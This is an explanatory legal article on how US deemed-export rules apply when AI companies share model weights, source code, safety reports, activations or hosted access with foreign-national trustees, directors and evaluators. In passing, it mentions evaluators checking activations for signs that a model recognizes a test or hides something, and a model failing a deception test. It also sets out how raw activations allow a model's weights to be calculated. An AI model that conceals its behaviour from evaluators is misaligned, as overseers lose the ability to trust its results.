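# Export controls and deemed-export rules on sharing AI model details with foreign-national overseers

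## How showing information to a person can count as an export

Under United States export law, showing certain technical information to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For decades the rule mattered mostly to chipmakers, telecommunications firms and university laboratories. AI companies must now consider it too, because they invite outsiders to check how dangerous their models are, and some of those outsiders may not be American.

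Suppose a company in San Francisco has trained a model but not yet released it. The company answers in part to a group of trustees, one of whom is a Canadian citizen living nearby on a work visa. Before giving her view on the release, she wants to load the model's weights on a machine in the company's office and probe them with an expert's help. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture and enough computing power can run the model.) She also wants the full records of the tests in which staff tried to get the model to help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Even though no file or person would leave the country, the company has to ask whether giving her this access would count as an export to Canada.

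### The statute, the agency and the definitions

The President signed the Export Control Reform Act on August 13, 2018, as part of a defense authorization act. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, explains that Congress authorized the President to control exports and told him to act mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that may also have military uses. BIS also keeps the Commerce Control List of items that get particular attention. Separate State Department rules cover weapons and their technical data.

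Congress put the deemed export into the Act itself. The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* defines "export" to include the "release or transfer of technology or source code" to a foreign person in the United States. A company disputing a deemed export can therefore hardly argue that BIS invented the concept. It has more room to argue about whether it released anything and, if so, what.

The EAR give the same definition in more detail. Under section 734.13 of BIS's *Part 734*, as it stood in August 2026, an export includes "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", such as a crate or an email sent to London. It also includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. BIS treats that release as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". A parallel rule covers releases abroad. If a British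 institute lawfully holds controlled American technology and shows it to a colleague from a third country, that can be a "deemed reexport".

In section 772.1 of the EAR, BIS defines "technology" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, as information "necessary for" the development, production, use, operation or repair of an item, or for a few similar activities. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a table of figures, a spoken remark or something a visitor works out by looking. BIS states in part 734 that information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR, with one exception for boycott rules. A memo on whether to delay a launch, for example, might be highly sensitive and still not be technology.

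A programming system converts a program's source code into object code, which a machine can execute. Of the two, only source code can give rise to a deemed export. A company can therefore give a compiled program to a foreign national in the United States without making a deemed export, though sending the same program abroad would be an ordinary export.

### Where the rule came from

The reasoning behind the rule is that a foreign national who learns something in the United States can take that knowledge home. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) traces the controls to the Export Administration Act of 1979. After that Act lapsed in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force until Congress passed a new export control law in 2018. A 1985 presidential directive had already exempted most university work by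 excluding "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

In March 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general called for a much wider rule. He wanted BIS to go by a person's country of birth as well as current citizenship. He also wanted BIS to change "and" to "or" in its definition of the "use" of an item, which read operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Under that definition, a foreign national who learned only how to operate a machine had not received "use" technology. BIS put both ideas out for comment in 2005, received 311 responses, many of them complaining of the burden, and withdrew the proposals in May 2006. It then handed the subject to an outside committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin.

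The committee reported in December 2007 that the regime "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose" and should end. The members thought other countries could supply an adversary with most of the knowledge the regime withheld. Organizations filed only about 900 applications a year, and three companies accounted for 54 percent of the recent ones. BIS rejected fewer than one percent. That low rate is weaker evidence that the regime was pointless than it looks, since BIS attached conditions to most approvals and some organizations presumably never applied for licenses they expected to be denied. Most of the export violations the members knew of, counting all types, involved US citizens, to whom the deemed-export rule does not apply. The committee proposed a much shorter control list and a class of "trusted entities" that could move people and knowledge internally without separate licenses.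 In exchange, the government would examine each person's loyalties more closely, considering factors such as birthplace and past residence.

Few of these recommendations were adopted. In early 2008 the NFTC (2008), a trade association, joined eleven other business groups in questioning whether they were practical. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) still had the old wording on what counts as a release. BIS (2016) rewrote the definitions of export, release, technology and foreign person, partly to match the State Department's arms rules, but it kept deemed exports, and Congress wrote them into statute two years later. The country to which a deemed export is made still depends on the person's current citizenship or permanent residency. "Use" still means all six activities together, unless an entry on the control list names fewer. That could matter to someone who learns only how to operate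 a model.

### The people who oversee AI companies

The rule applies regardless of job title, but a person's role is a fair guide to what they will ask to see.

Corporate trustees hold some power over a company without being ordinary shareholders. For example, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect some of the company's directors but have no financial stake in it. Trustees can do most of their work from summaries of test results, risk reports and incident reports, and few want access to the model weights. Non-employee directors tend to see more because they have to approve decisions. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee receives briefings on the safety evaluations of major models and can delay a launch. A director in that position will want the findings before release, and probably the plan for protecting the weights from theft.

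Advisory councils have no vote. In 2025, OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it on how its products affect users. Such a council asks about product behavior and research on users, and seldom has reason to look at code.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company for a time, and they get the closest access to its systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own and whether developers could control them, does this kind of work. Its requests can include unreleased models with the safeguards switched off, training records, the model's written reasoning and internal documents.

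Foreign government testing institutes also need early access to a model on the company's servers and enough technical explanation to interpret the results, and they usually work from abroad. The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. If the testers are in London, any technical file the company sends them leaves the United States, so the company has to consider the rules on ordinary exports before those on deemed exports.

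### The five questions that decide a case

A company can work through any of these requests by asking five questions in order. It can often stop before the end.

1. **Is the recipient a foreign person?** BIS excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected refugees and asylees. The definition takes in everyone else, and also foreign governments and organizations that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. The Canadian trustee on a work visa is a foreign person. If she held a green card, nothing the company showed her in San Francisco would be a deemed export. Sending the file to her laptop in Toronto would still be an export, because crossing the border is enough.

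2. **Does the company release anything?** Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a foreign person's inspection of an item is a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code, though a conversation or a written exchange can be one too. Walking past racks of servers reveals nothing of the kind. Direct access to weights is the clearest case on the other side: Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself". Lawyers disagree about someone who merely types questions into a model on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay of June 2026, treats the idea that this is a release as a considerable stretch, and no court has decided the point.

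3. **Is the information subject to the EAR, and is it on the control list?** Nearly everything in the United States is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. Published information is out. So are the results of fundamental research, which BIS's *Deemed Exports* guidance describes as work "ordinarily published and shared broadly within the scientific community". A safety paper that the company means to publish may therefore be free to share when the training code behind it is not. BIS also warns in part 734 against confusing "subject to the EAR" with "needs a license". A listed item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which points to the reasons for controlling it. Everything else that is subject to the EAR goes into a residual class called EAR99 and usually needs no license. Weights had their own entry, ECCN 4E091, from January 2025, but BIS never enforced it and has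 since rescinded the rule that created it, as Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports.

4. **Does a release to that country, or for that use, need a license?** The same document can need a license for a Chinese citizen and none for a Canadian, because the reasons for control apply to some countries and not to others. Use can matter as much as nationality. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new license requirement for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data center stands. BIS can also write to a single company and tell it that it now needs a license for a named transaction. Such an "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, with no public rulemaking, as Rozenshtein explains, and BIS used one in June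 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. An answer of "no license required" is good only until a letter like that arrives.

5. **Does a license exception apply?** An exception is a standing permission to make, on stated conditions, an export that would otherwise need a license. If none fits, the company has to apply to BIS and wait. In the 2007 fiscal year the wait averaged 40 days, not counting time on hold, by the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's figures. Most applicants then wanted to hire a foreign national as a permanent employee, so the process grew up around résumés and job descriptions, which suit a trustee rather badly.

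For the Canadian trustee, loading the weights is very probably a release. But with ECCN 4E091 gone, the weights are likely to be EAR99 unless another entry covers them. If they are EAR99, the company would need no license for her unless BIS had sent it a letter or an end-use or recipient control applied. The danger tests may raise more export-control problems than the weights. A table of scores is unlikely to contain anything a person needs to build or run the model, but a transcript in which the model correctly explains how to produce a dangerous pathogen contains information about the pathogen, and the control list has separate entries for that. The company therefore has to repeat the analysis for each kind of document in the file.

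## Which overseers count as foreign persons

Whether an overseer is a foreign person depends on citizenship and immigration status, and is usually quick to establish. The company must also determine which country a foreign person belongs to for export purposes, and where the overseer will be when the information arrives. People often confuse these questions. A US citizen who is abroad can receive an export, and a Canadian with a green card can read a model's source code in California without an export taking place.

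### Citizens, green-card holders and visa holders

Under the EAR, US citizens, green-card holders and protected refugees and asylees are not foreign persons, and this exclusion depends only on legal status. BIS confirms in its guidance that the deemed-export rule does not apply to naturalized citizens, so it does not cover a director who grew up in Moscow and became a US citizen last year. Someone whose asylum application is pending is still a foreign person.

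Anyone else without one of these statuses also counts as a foreign person. UW Research's *Foreign Person*, a compliance page at the University of Washington, says the term includes people on study and work visas. Time in the country makes no difference, so an evaluator who has spent fifteen years in San Francisco on successive visas is still a foreign person, while a colleague who received a green card last week is not.

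The EAR also use the term "U.S. person", which can overlap with "foreign person". For some sections, BIS counts "any person in the United States" as a US person. One of them is section 744.6, which restricts the help that US persons may give to certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence programs. That section therefore limits the conduct of an overseer in California on a visa, even though she is a foreign person when the company shows her its source code. A company that applied this definition of "U.S. person" to deemed exports could wrongly conclude that nobody in its US office was a foreign person.

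### Which country a foreign person belongs to

A person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines their country, so an Indian citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of Australia counts as Australian, even if he keeps his Indian passport. The rule can also make things harder for the company, because a German citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of China counts as Chinese. The company needs to know when the person acquired each status. A copy of one passport will not show this, and discrimination law limits how the company may ask.

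BIS calls this its "general policy," but if a person's status is uncertain, the company should ask the agency, which will decide where the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties are strongest. BIS gives the example of someone who may be involved in prohibited missile or nuclear activities. An ordinary family history can also make a person's status uncertain. Someone who was both British and Iranian from birth has no most recent citizenship, and the regulation contains no tie-breaker, so asking BIS seems the only safe course.

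BIS created the most-recent-country rule by regulation and could presumably change it the same way. The definition in the U.S. Code does not specify which country receives a deemed export.

BIS can also impose controls that apply to foreign nationals of every country. Its June 2026 directive to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so it treated Canadian and Chinese citizens the same way.

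### How the arms-export rules differ

The State Department has separate rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An AI company that builds systems for the armed forces may have to deal with them, but one with only civilian business may never do so. The two sets of rules define a foreign person in essentially the same way, but they differ on which country they treat that person as belonging to.

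Under section 120.50 of the ITAR, as it appeared in the legal database Lexaris in September 2026, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". A former citizenship therefore always counts, but a former permanent residency never does. A 2022 client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the example of a Haitian citizen who later becomes a Canadian citizen. The EAR treats her as Canadian, but the ITAR treats her as both Canadian and Haitian, so the company needs authorization that works for both countries.

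*International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a rule the Department of State proposed that February, would have counted only the citizenships a person still holds. In its alert, WSGR welcomed the change because the existing test put companies at risk of breaking anti-discrimination law in Australia, Canada and the European Union. The proposal would have made the Haitian-Canadian simply Canadian under both regimes if she had renounced her Haitian citizenship. But the words "has held" were still in the regulation in September 2026, so a company that relied on the proposal would be applying a test that never took effect.

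### Why a US citizen can still receive an export

A company that emails its training code to London, or carries it there on a laptop, has exported it to the United Kingdom even if the person who opens it is a US citizen, because crossing the border is enough for an ordinary export. The company has to check for both kinds of export, which Harvard Law Review describes as one "by territory" and one "by citizenship".

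BIS excludes some transfers in section 734.18 of the EAR. For example, a US citizen in London can give a file to another US citizen there without it counting as a new transfer, as long as no foreign person learns its contents and neither citizen is barred from having it. The company must still get the file to London lawfully.

Under section 734.18, sending, taking or storing unclassified technology is not an export if the data stays encrypted from sender to recipient and nobody else has the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be equally effective, and nobody may intentionally store the file in a country under a US arms embargo. A director can therefore carry a properly encrypted laptop to London without exporting the technology on it.

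Under section 734.15, anyone who causes a release, even to himself, needs the same authorization as for an export to the person who learns the contents. When a British director in London decrypts a controlled file, encryption therefore no longer removes the need for authorization. This is less clear for a US citizen in London, since BIS defines a release as disclosure to a foreign person, and arguably nothing is released when she opens the file. The ITAR are stricter, because section 120.56 treats using a password or key to decrypt technical data abroad as a release, whoever does it. The ITAR's encryption rule also requires the recipient to be the sender, a US person *in the United States* or someone with authorization, which excludes most Americans abroad.

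### Foreign evaluators and government institutes

The foreign-person test applies to organizations too. A private evaluator's status depends on where it is organized, but a foreign government body, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, is always a foreign person, and so is an international organization. BIS expressly includes diplomatic missions, so a company that gave its source code to the British embassy in Washington would be giving it to a foreign person even though the code stayed in the United States.

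A British evaluator could set up a US company to do its American work. That company would not be a foreign person, but its employees would keep their own status, so showing source code to one of them on a work visa in San Francisco would still be a deemed export. The answer is less clear if the British evaluator sends a US citizen to San Francisco to collect a technical file. She is not a foreign person, but her employer is, and the AI developer knows that it is really supplying her employer. The developer would therefore be unwise to rely on her citizenship.

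American law continues to apply to technology that is lawfully in London. If the institute shows American source code to a Brazilian colleague there, it makes a deemed reexport to Brazil, but showing the code to a British colleague there is not a deemed reexport. Congress's definition of a reexport in the U.S. Code is wider and includes a release to any foreign person outside the United States. BIS has a separate category, the in-country transfer, for a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, which could apply if the institute passed the code to another British organization.

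Section 734.20 removes many deemed reexports. The institute may show the code to its Brazilian colleague if it is itself authorized to have the code and knows that a US company could send the same code to Brazil under a license exception or without a license. She need not be an employee. If a US company would need a license for Brazil, though, her employment becomes important, because BIS makes further allowances for "permanent and regular" employees:

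- The institute may share the code with employees who are nationals only of countries on a list of close US partners, provided the release takes place in one of those countries or in the United States.
- It may share the code with other employees if it has procedures against diversion and meets one of several further conditions. For example, the employee may hold a security clearance from the host government. Otherwise the institute can have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel there or a continuing salary from there.

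A permanent and regular employee must have either a job lasting at least a year or a long-term contract to work full time, only for the organization and under its direction. A professor who advises the institute two days a month does not qualify. In BIS's example, a firm that wants to share controlled technology with a worker from another country who is not a permanent employee must first obtain any license it would need to send the technology to that country.

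The eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* sets out comparable ITAR allowances for regular employees of foreign organizations. A December 2025 rule in the Federal Register also made the United Kingdom's national departments and agencies eligible for an exemption that allows some defense trade with Britain and Australia without a license. The exemption does not cover items on an Excluded Technology List (DLA Piper, 2026). A private British evaluator would have to qualify for the exemption separately.

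### Five members of one board

Suppose an AI company has a five-member safety board. The table gives each member's status and country. What the company may show them also depends on the material.

| Board member | Status under the EAR | Country under the EAR | Difference under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen living in London | Not a foreign person | None for a release to her; a file sent to London is an export to the United Kingdom | Same status, but stricter rules on encrypted files |
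| Canadian citizen in California with a green card | Not a foreign person | None while she is in the United States | None |
| British citizen living in London | Foreign person | United Kingdom | Any former citizenship also counts |
| Indian citizen in the United States on a visa | Foreign person | India | Any former citizenship also counts |
| Chinese-born Canadian citizen in the United States on a visa | Foreign person | Canada | China also counts if she ever held Chinese citizenship |

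The US citizen can fly to San Francisco and read anything there without causing a deemed export. If she takes a paper copy home, she exports it to the United Kingdom. Having a British passport as well would not change her status. If she explained controlled source code to a French colleague in London, she would make a deemed reexport to France.

The company needs to do little about the Canadian with a green card while she stays in the United States. If she gave up permanent residency, she would become a foreign person, and later releases to her in California would be deemed exports to Canada.

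For the British member, ordinary exports and deemed exports usually have the same destination. Sending him a file in London is an ordinary export to the United Kingdom, and showing it to him in San Francisco is a deemed export to the United Kingdom. But if the company emails him the file while he is in Dubai, then despite his British nationality, it is exporting to the United Arab Emirates.

The Indian member is a foreign person until he becomes a U.S. permanent resident, even if he has waited years for a green card. If he had become a permanent resident of Canada before moving to the United States and still held that status, his country would be Canada under the EAR and both India and Canada under the ITAR.

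The two regimes differ most in how they treat a Chinese-born Canadian. Under the EAR, she counts as Canadian because that is her more recent citizenship. The inspector general's 2004 proposal to consider country of birth would have made China count too. Under the ITAR, if she was ever a Chinese citizen, a release to her is an export to China as well as Canada, and the State Department's general policy is to refuse arms exports to China. She has probably lost her Chinese citizenship, since Chinese law generally ends it when a citizen settles abroad and naturalizes there. In that case, the 2022 proposal would have treated her as only Canadian. If she was born in China to Canadian parents and never held Chinese citizenship, the ITAR already treats her that way.

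## Which kinds of access release technology: weights, code, documents and hosted use

Access can be a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code to a foreign person. Once a company knows that an overseer is a foreign person, it therefore has to look at what she wants to see. A copy of a model's weights would give her most of what she needs to run the model anywhere, while a chat window would give her little beyond answers.

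Even then, the company may not need a license. It should still know which kinds of access count as releases, because BIS could impose a license requirement at short notice.

### What an inspection has to reveal

BIS explained when an inspection counts as a release in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that rewrote its main definitions. The inspection must "actually reveal" the technology, and "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily enough. "Theoretical or potential access" is not enough either, because the foreign person has not yet learned anything. BIS dropped older wording that covered visual inspection of American equipment and facilities, because people can look at a machine without learning how to make one.

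Some commenters wanted BIS to add "actually" or "substantively" to the regulation. BIS declined, saying its intent was already clear. The word "actually" therefore appears only in BIS's published explanation, which is good evidence of what the agency meant in 2016 but binds it less firmly than regulatory text would.

A company can also make a deemed export without a release. Section 734.13, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code. A commenter found "otherwise transferring" confusing, but BIS kept it, explaining that releases are a subset of transfers. Handing a foreign evaluator a drive that she has not yet opened may be a transfer without a release.

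Under separate provisions for passwords, a company that gives a foreign trustee a password to its training code releases nothing until she uses it. When she opens the code, she causes the release herself and is responsible for having any necessary authorization, even if she did not know the code was controlled. The company needs a comparable authorization to hand over the password if it knows that an unauthorized release will result. Oversight bodies ask for passwords in order to read the protected material, so the company could hardly claim not to know that a release would follow.

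The table lists the main kinds of access, roughly from most to least revealing. It covers only whether each kind involves a release, and assumes the overseer is a foreign person.

| Access | Is it a release? | How sure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Yes | Very likely, though no court has ruled |
| Weights on company hardware | Yes, if she can read the files | Likely |
| Source code | Yes | Nearly certain |
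| Architecture and training documents | Yes, where they explain how to build or run the model | Nearly certain for detailed documents |
| Tools showing the model's internal activity | Depends on how much detail they show | Unsettled |
| Hosted access without safeguards | Probably not a release of the model | BIS's opinions support this, but Commerce took the opposite view in June 2026 |
| Ordinary hosted access | Probably not | Same support and same dispute |
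| Oral briefing | Yes, if the speaker explains technology | Nearly certain |
| Published report | No | Nearly certain |

### The weights

Weights are not source code, so giving someone a copy is a release only if the weights are "technology". In a January 2025 rule, BIS seems to have thought they were, because it gave the weights of some models the control list number 4E091, where the E marks technology and a D would have marked software. BIS later rescinded the rule, which removed the entry without settling what weights are. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, traces that wording to at least 1996, so it is weak evidence about neural networks.

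A company could argue that weights are more like object code, because a machine runs them and no person can read them. If a court agreed, showing weights to a foreign national in San Francisco would not be a deemed export, since section 734.13 excludes object code. But object code consists of instructions, while weights are numbers that a separate program uses. The argument might be worth making in court, but a company that relied on it to share a model would be taking a real risk.

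A large model might have a trillion weights, and BIS has not explained whether inspecting them on the company's own hardware "reveals" information that no person could take in. In practice, an evaluator would use software to read the file. Weight files also commonly list the name and dimensions of each layer, so opening one briefly can reveal much of the model's architecture. An evaluator who can open the files has therefore very probably received technology, even if she cannot copy them.

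The company can avoid much of this by letting the overseer run the model without being able to open its files. She is then much like someone using the model over the internet, even if the machine is in the same room.

### Code, documents and briefings

Source code is the easiest case because the regulation names it. When a foreign evaluator reads a company's unpublished training code, that counts as a release, even if she keeps no copy.

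Whether sharing a document releases technology depends on its contents. A paper that sets out a model's architecture, training data mix and the settings that made training work is information for developing a model, and sending it to a foreign person is a written exchange of technology. A board paper with the cost and expected completion date of the same training run contains little or no technology. The EAR also exclude "non-proprietary system descriptions", which may cover a general outline of how such models work but are unlikely to cover the internal documents an overseer wants.

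The same test applies to oral briefings and documents. BIS's remark about seeing an item briefly concerned inspection, and even a short conversation can release a great deal of technology. An engineer who tells a foreign director that a model failed a deception test has probably released none. But if the director asks how the team fixed the problem, a description of the new training method may well be technology. The company may find such conversations harder to control than files, since directors are supposed to ask these questions.

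### Tools that show a model's internal activity

Some evaluators ask for activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, to look for signs that the model has recognized a test or is hiding something. BIS does not appear to have published guidance on whether sharing activations releases technology. The answer probably depends on how much the activations are processed before evaluators see them.

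A model's layers consist largely of matrix multiplications. Each one multiplies a matrix of weights *W* by a list of numbers *x* to give the output *y* = *Wx*. An evaluator who records enough pairs of inputs and outputs can calculate *W*. If *x* contains *n* numbers, she needs *n* linearly independent inputs. With these inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the corresponding outputs as the columns of *Y*, *W* = *YX*⁻¹. Each word-piece of text supplies one input, so if *n* is 10,000, she needs at least 10,000 word-pieces, about as much text as a long magazine article. Rounding errors complicate the calculation, and she needs the values immediately before and after the multiplication, but some research tools supply those values.

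An evaluator with unrestricted access to raw activations is therefore close to having the weights. Until she calculates them, the company can say that she has only potential access. But the activations may already reveal technology, such as the size and arrangement of the layers. A tool that reports only whether the model seems to have recognized a test reveals far less, and is probably closer to hosted use.

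### Hosted use and the three cloud opinions

A user of a hosted model sends text over a network and receives text back, while the weights and code stay on the company's servers. BIS has never issued an opinion on this arrangement for AI models, but it has answered three questions about cloud computing.

In October 2008, a cloud provider asked whether renting out computing power counted as exporting. BIS (2009) answered that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not sending the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about the user's nationality. However, section 744.6 still barred it from knowingly helping with certain weapons programs, and any manuals, instructions or advice it gave users would be technology subject to the EAR if they were not publicly available. An AI company that prepares a private user guide for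 an evaluator should therefore treat the guide separately from the access, though the guide will often be EAR99.

The next opinion, listed in BIS's *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (January 11, 2011), concerned foreign network administrators who might see customers' controlled files on a provider's servers. BIS concluded that the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, and so made no deemed export if an administrator saw the files. Burns (2011), on an export-law blog, pointed out that the problem went well beyond cloud providers, since foreign administrators could intercept data at many points on the internet. BIS did not decide whether the customer might be making a deemed export. An AI company that keeps its weights on rented servers is in the customer's position, but it can now cite the 2016 rule, under which an administrator's potential access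 is not a release.

In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS considered a case closer to a hosted model, in which users ran an application on an American server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the user "sends its data to the cloud for processing" and gets processed data back. The application was encryption software that normally needed a license for some foreign government users, but BIS saw no basis for requiring one when they used it on a server in the United States. That helps a foreign government institute that wants to test a model remotely.

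DeButts (2014), a lawyer, thought the third opinion completed the guidance on how software companies could serve users abroad without export authorization. BIS had been a little more cautious, writing that "there may be export of technology in this context" without saying what technology. The opinion described data that a user sends for processing, but a model's answer can also contain facts the user never supplied. If an answer explains how to make something on the control list, the answer itself may be controlled even though the model has not been released.

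The opinions also depend on their facts. The provider in the 2009 opinion, for example, could not see what its customers were running, while an AI company supplies the model and can usually read the conversation. But the basic reason for the 2009 and 2014 answers, that the provider does not send the user the software, also applies to a hosted model. Mayer Brown noted in June 2026 that the three opinions were still on BIS's website and that industry widely relied on them. The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models treated access as something BIS could license, an approach the firm called novel.

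Removing a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, does not give the user its weights or code. The argument that hosted use releases the model itself is therefore no stronger for an evaluator using the model without safeguards than for an ordinary customer. But the evaluator's transcripts are much more likely to contain controlled information, and the company has to review them separately.

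### Can a model's answers release the model?

The main argument that hosted use can be a release relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of prompts, records its answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model has different weights but may acquire some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories have distilled its models. Harvard Law Review expected the Commerce Department to cite this risk to argue that access is equivalent to release. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that fear of distillation by a China-linked group had partly prompted the June order. Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue with it.

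The argument for controlling hosted use has some force as policy. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that hosted models give foreigners "access to capability rather than possession of technology". If export controls exist to deny capabilities to adversaries, it may seem odd to control a file but not a service that provides much of the same benefit.

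The regulation's wording is less helpful to the government. As the Harvard Law Review points out, engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, but BIS does not treat giving a foreign national object code in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, a chat session probably should not count as a release just because someone could use it to distill the model. A hosted user is also further from the technology than someone with object code, who has the whole program.

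This reply is strongest for people inside the United States, because the object-code exclusion applies only to deemed exports. For a user in London, the company has to rely more on the 2014 opinion and on the fact that the model has not left the United States.

The government might do better to argue that the recorded answers are themselves technology, because they are training data for another model. The user has received the answers, so this argument would avoid the problem of potential access. But the government would have to show that the particular answers were necessary to develop something, and the answers to a few hundred safety tests seem unlikely to meet that standard. The argument would be stronger against someone who had collected millions of detailed answers on subjects chosen to train a competing model.

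### An unpublished safety report

Suppose the company's safety team has written a report on a model due for release in two months. The report contains test scores, a description of a new training method and transcripts of the model's answers. The company plans to publish a shorter version on launch day, but wants to send the full report now to a British trustee in London.

The test scores are probably not technology, so the EAR may not cover them. The training method probably is technology, and some transcripts may contain it. The company can consider three exclusions for the training method and any transcripts that contain it.

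The first, in section 734.7, removes information that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The full report does not qualify, because a plan to publish it is not enough. The section also makes an allowance for drafts submitted with the intention of publishing them if they are accepted, to recipients such as journal reviewers, conference organizers and researchers doing fundamental research. This clearly covers a foreign scientist reviewing the paper for a journal, but not a trustee deciding whether to release the model.

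The company could solve the problem by putting the report online before sending it. BIS confirmed in its 2016 final rule that published technology is outside the EAR, although a commenter on the proposed rule had called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure. Some encryption software and code for making firearms are exceptions. Publishing the shorter version excludes only its contents from the EAR, not anything the company cut.

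Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also invoke this exclusion for its models by arguing that they were already widely available. That argument seems hard to make for the weights, which the public never received.

Section 734.8 excludes technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS consolidated the separate provisions for universities, federal agencies and businesses in 2016, so a company's safety team can qualify if it does research of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and is free to publish the results. Waiting until launch day to publish does not necessarily disqualify the research. BIS had proposed to require publication without delay, but dropped the condition after a commenter pointed out that researchers often publish late for reasons unrelated to sensitivity.

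The team plans to leave part of the training method out of its published account. Once a company decides to keep part of its results proprietary, that part becomes subject to the EAR. If the team intended to publish the full account, the company could reasonably argue that the draft was already outside the EAR. An outside evaluator's findings can also be subject to the EAR if her contract lets the company veto publication. The company may check that she has not inadvertently disclosed proprietary information it gave her, but a general right to suppress her findings is a restriction on publication. If the company later lifts that restriction, the findings can again fall outside the EAR.

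The exclusion also covers only what arises from the research. A company that shares unpublished weights or code with a university for a safety study cannot treat them as outside the EAR merely because the researchers will publish their findings.

Under section 734.18, sending the report to London with end-to-end encryption can avoid counting as an export, but an ordinary document-sharing service that holds the keys would not qualify. BIS allows organizations to decrypt and re-encrypt files inside their own networks, for example to scan for viruses, but does not let them define a single network that spans several countries.

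Encryption solves the company's problem of delivering the report, but the trustee has to read it to provide oversight. Any license requirement for the United Kingdom still applies when she opens the file.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill the US House passed on January 12, 2026, would let BIS control hosted use directly by adding "remote access" to the export control statute alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item through a network, from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

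The definition could cover a Canadian trustee in San Francisco who used a model on a server in Oregon, because the foreign person need not be abroad. It includes negligent as well as deliberate access, although the bill does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove for a crime. The penalties would extend to companies that unlawfully provide access. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

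The version that the US House of Representatives passed in the previous Congress applied only to items on the Commerce Control List. The 2026 text applies to any item subject to US jurisdiction under the Act. This difference now matters for AI models because BIS has rescinded the entry for weights. Under the earlier wording, the government would first have had to list a model or find an existing entry that covered it.

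In the debate, supporters mostly talked about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill defined remote access as access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text has no such limit. Under it, a British evaluator is a foreign person, just as a Chinese evaluator is.

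The bill is evidence that BIS lacks this power now. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS needed additional authority, which the June order seemed to depend on BIS already having. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote use of chips is also consistent with BIS lacking this power. The rule requires licenses for the chips in certain data centers, so it does not depend on treating a customer's login as an export.

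The definition of release and BIS's own opinions are better grounds than this bill for doubting that BIS can control ordinary hosted use. One chamber's vote does not change the law, and courts usually give little weight to an unfinished bill when they interpret a statute from an earlier Congress. Legislators also sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have. Representative Gabe Amo, who supported the bill for the Democrats, said only that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access.

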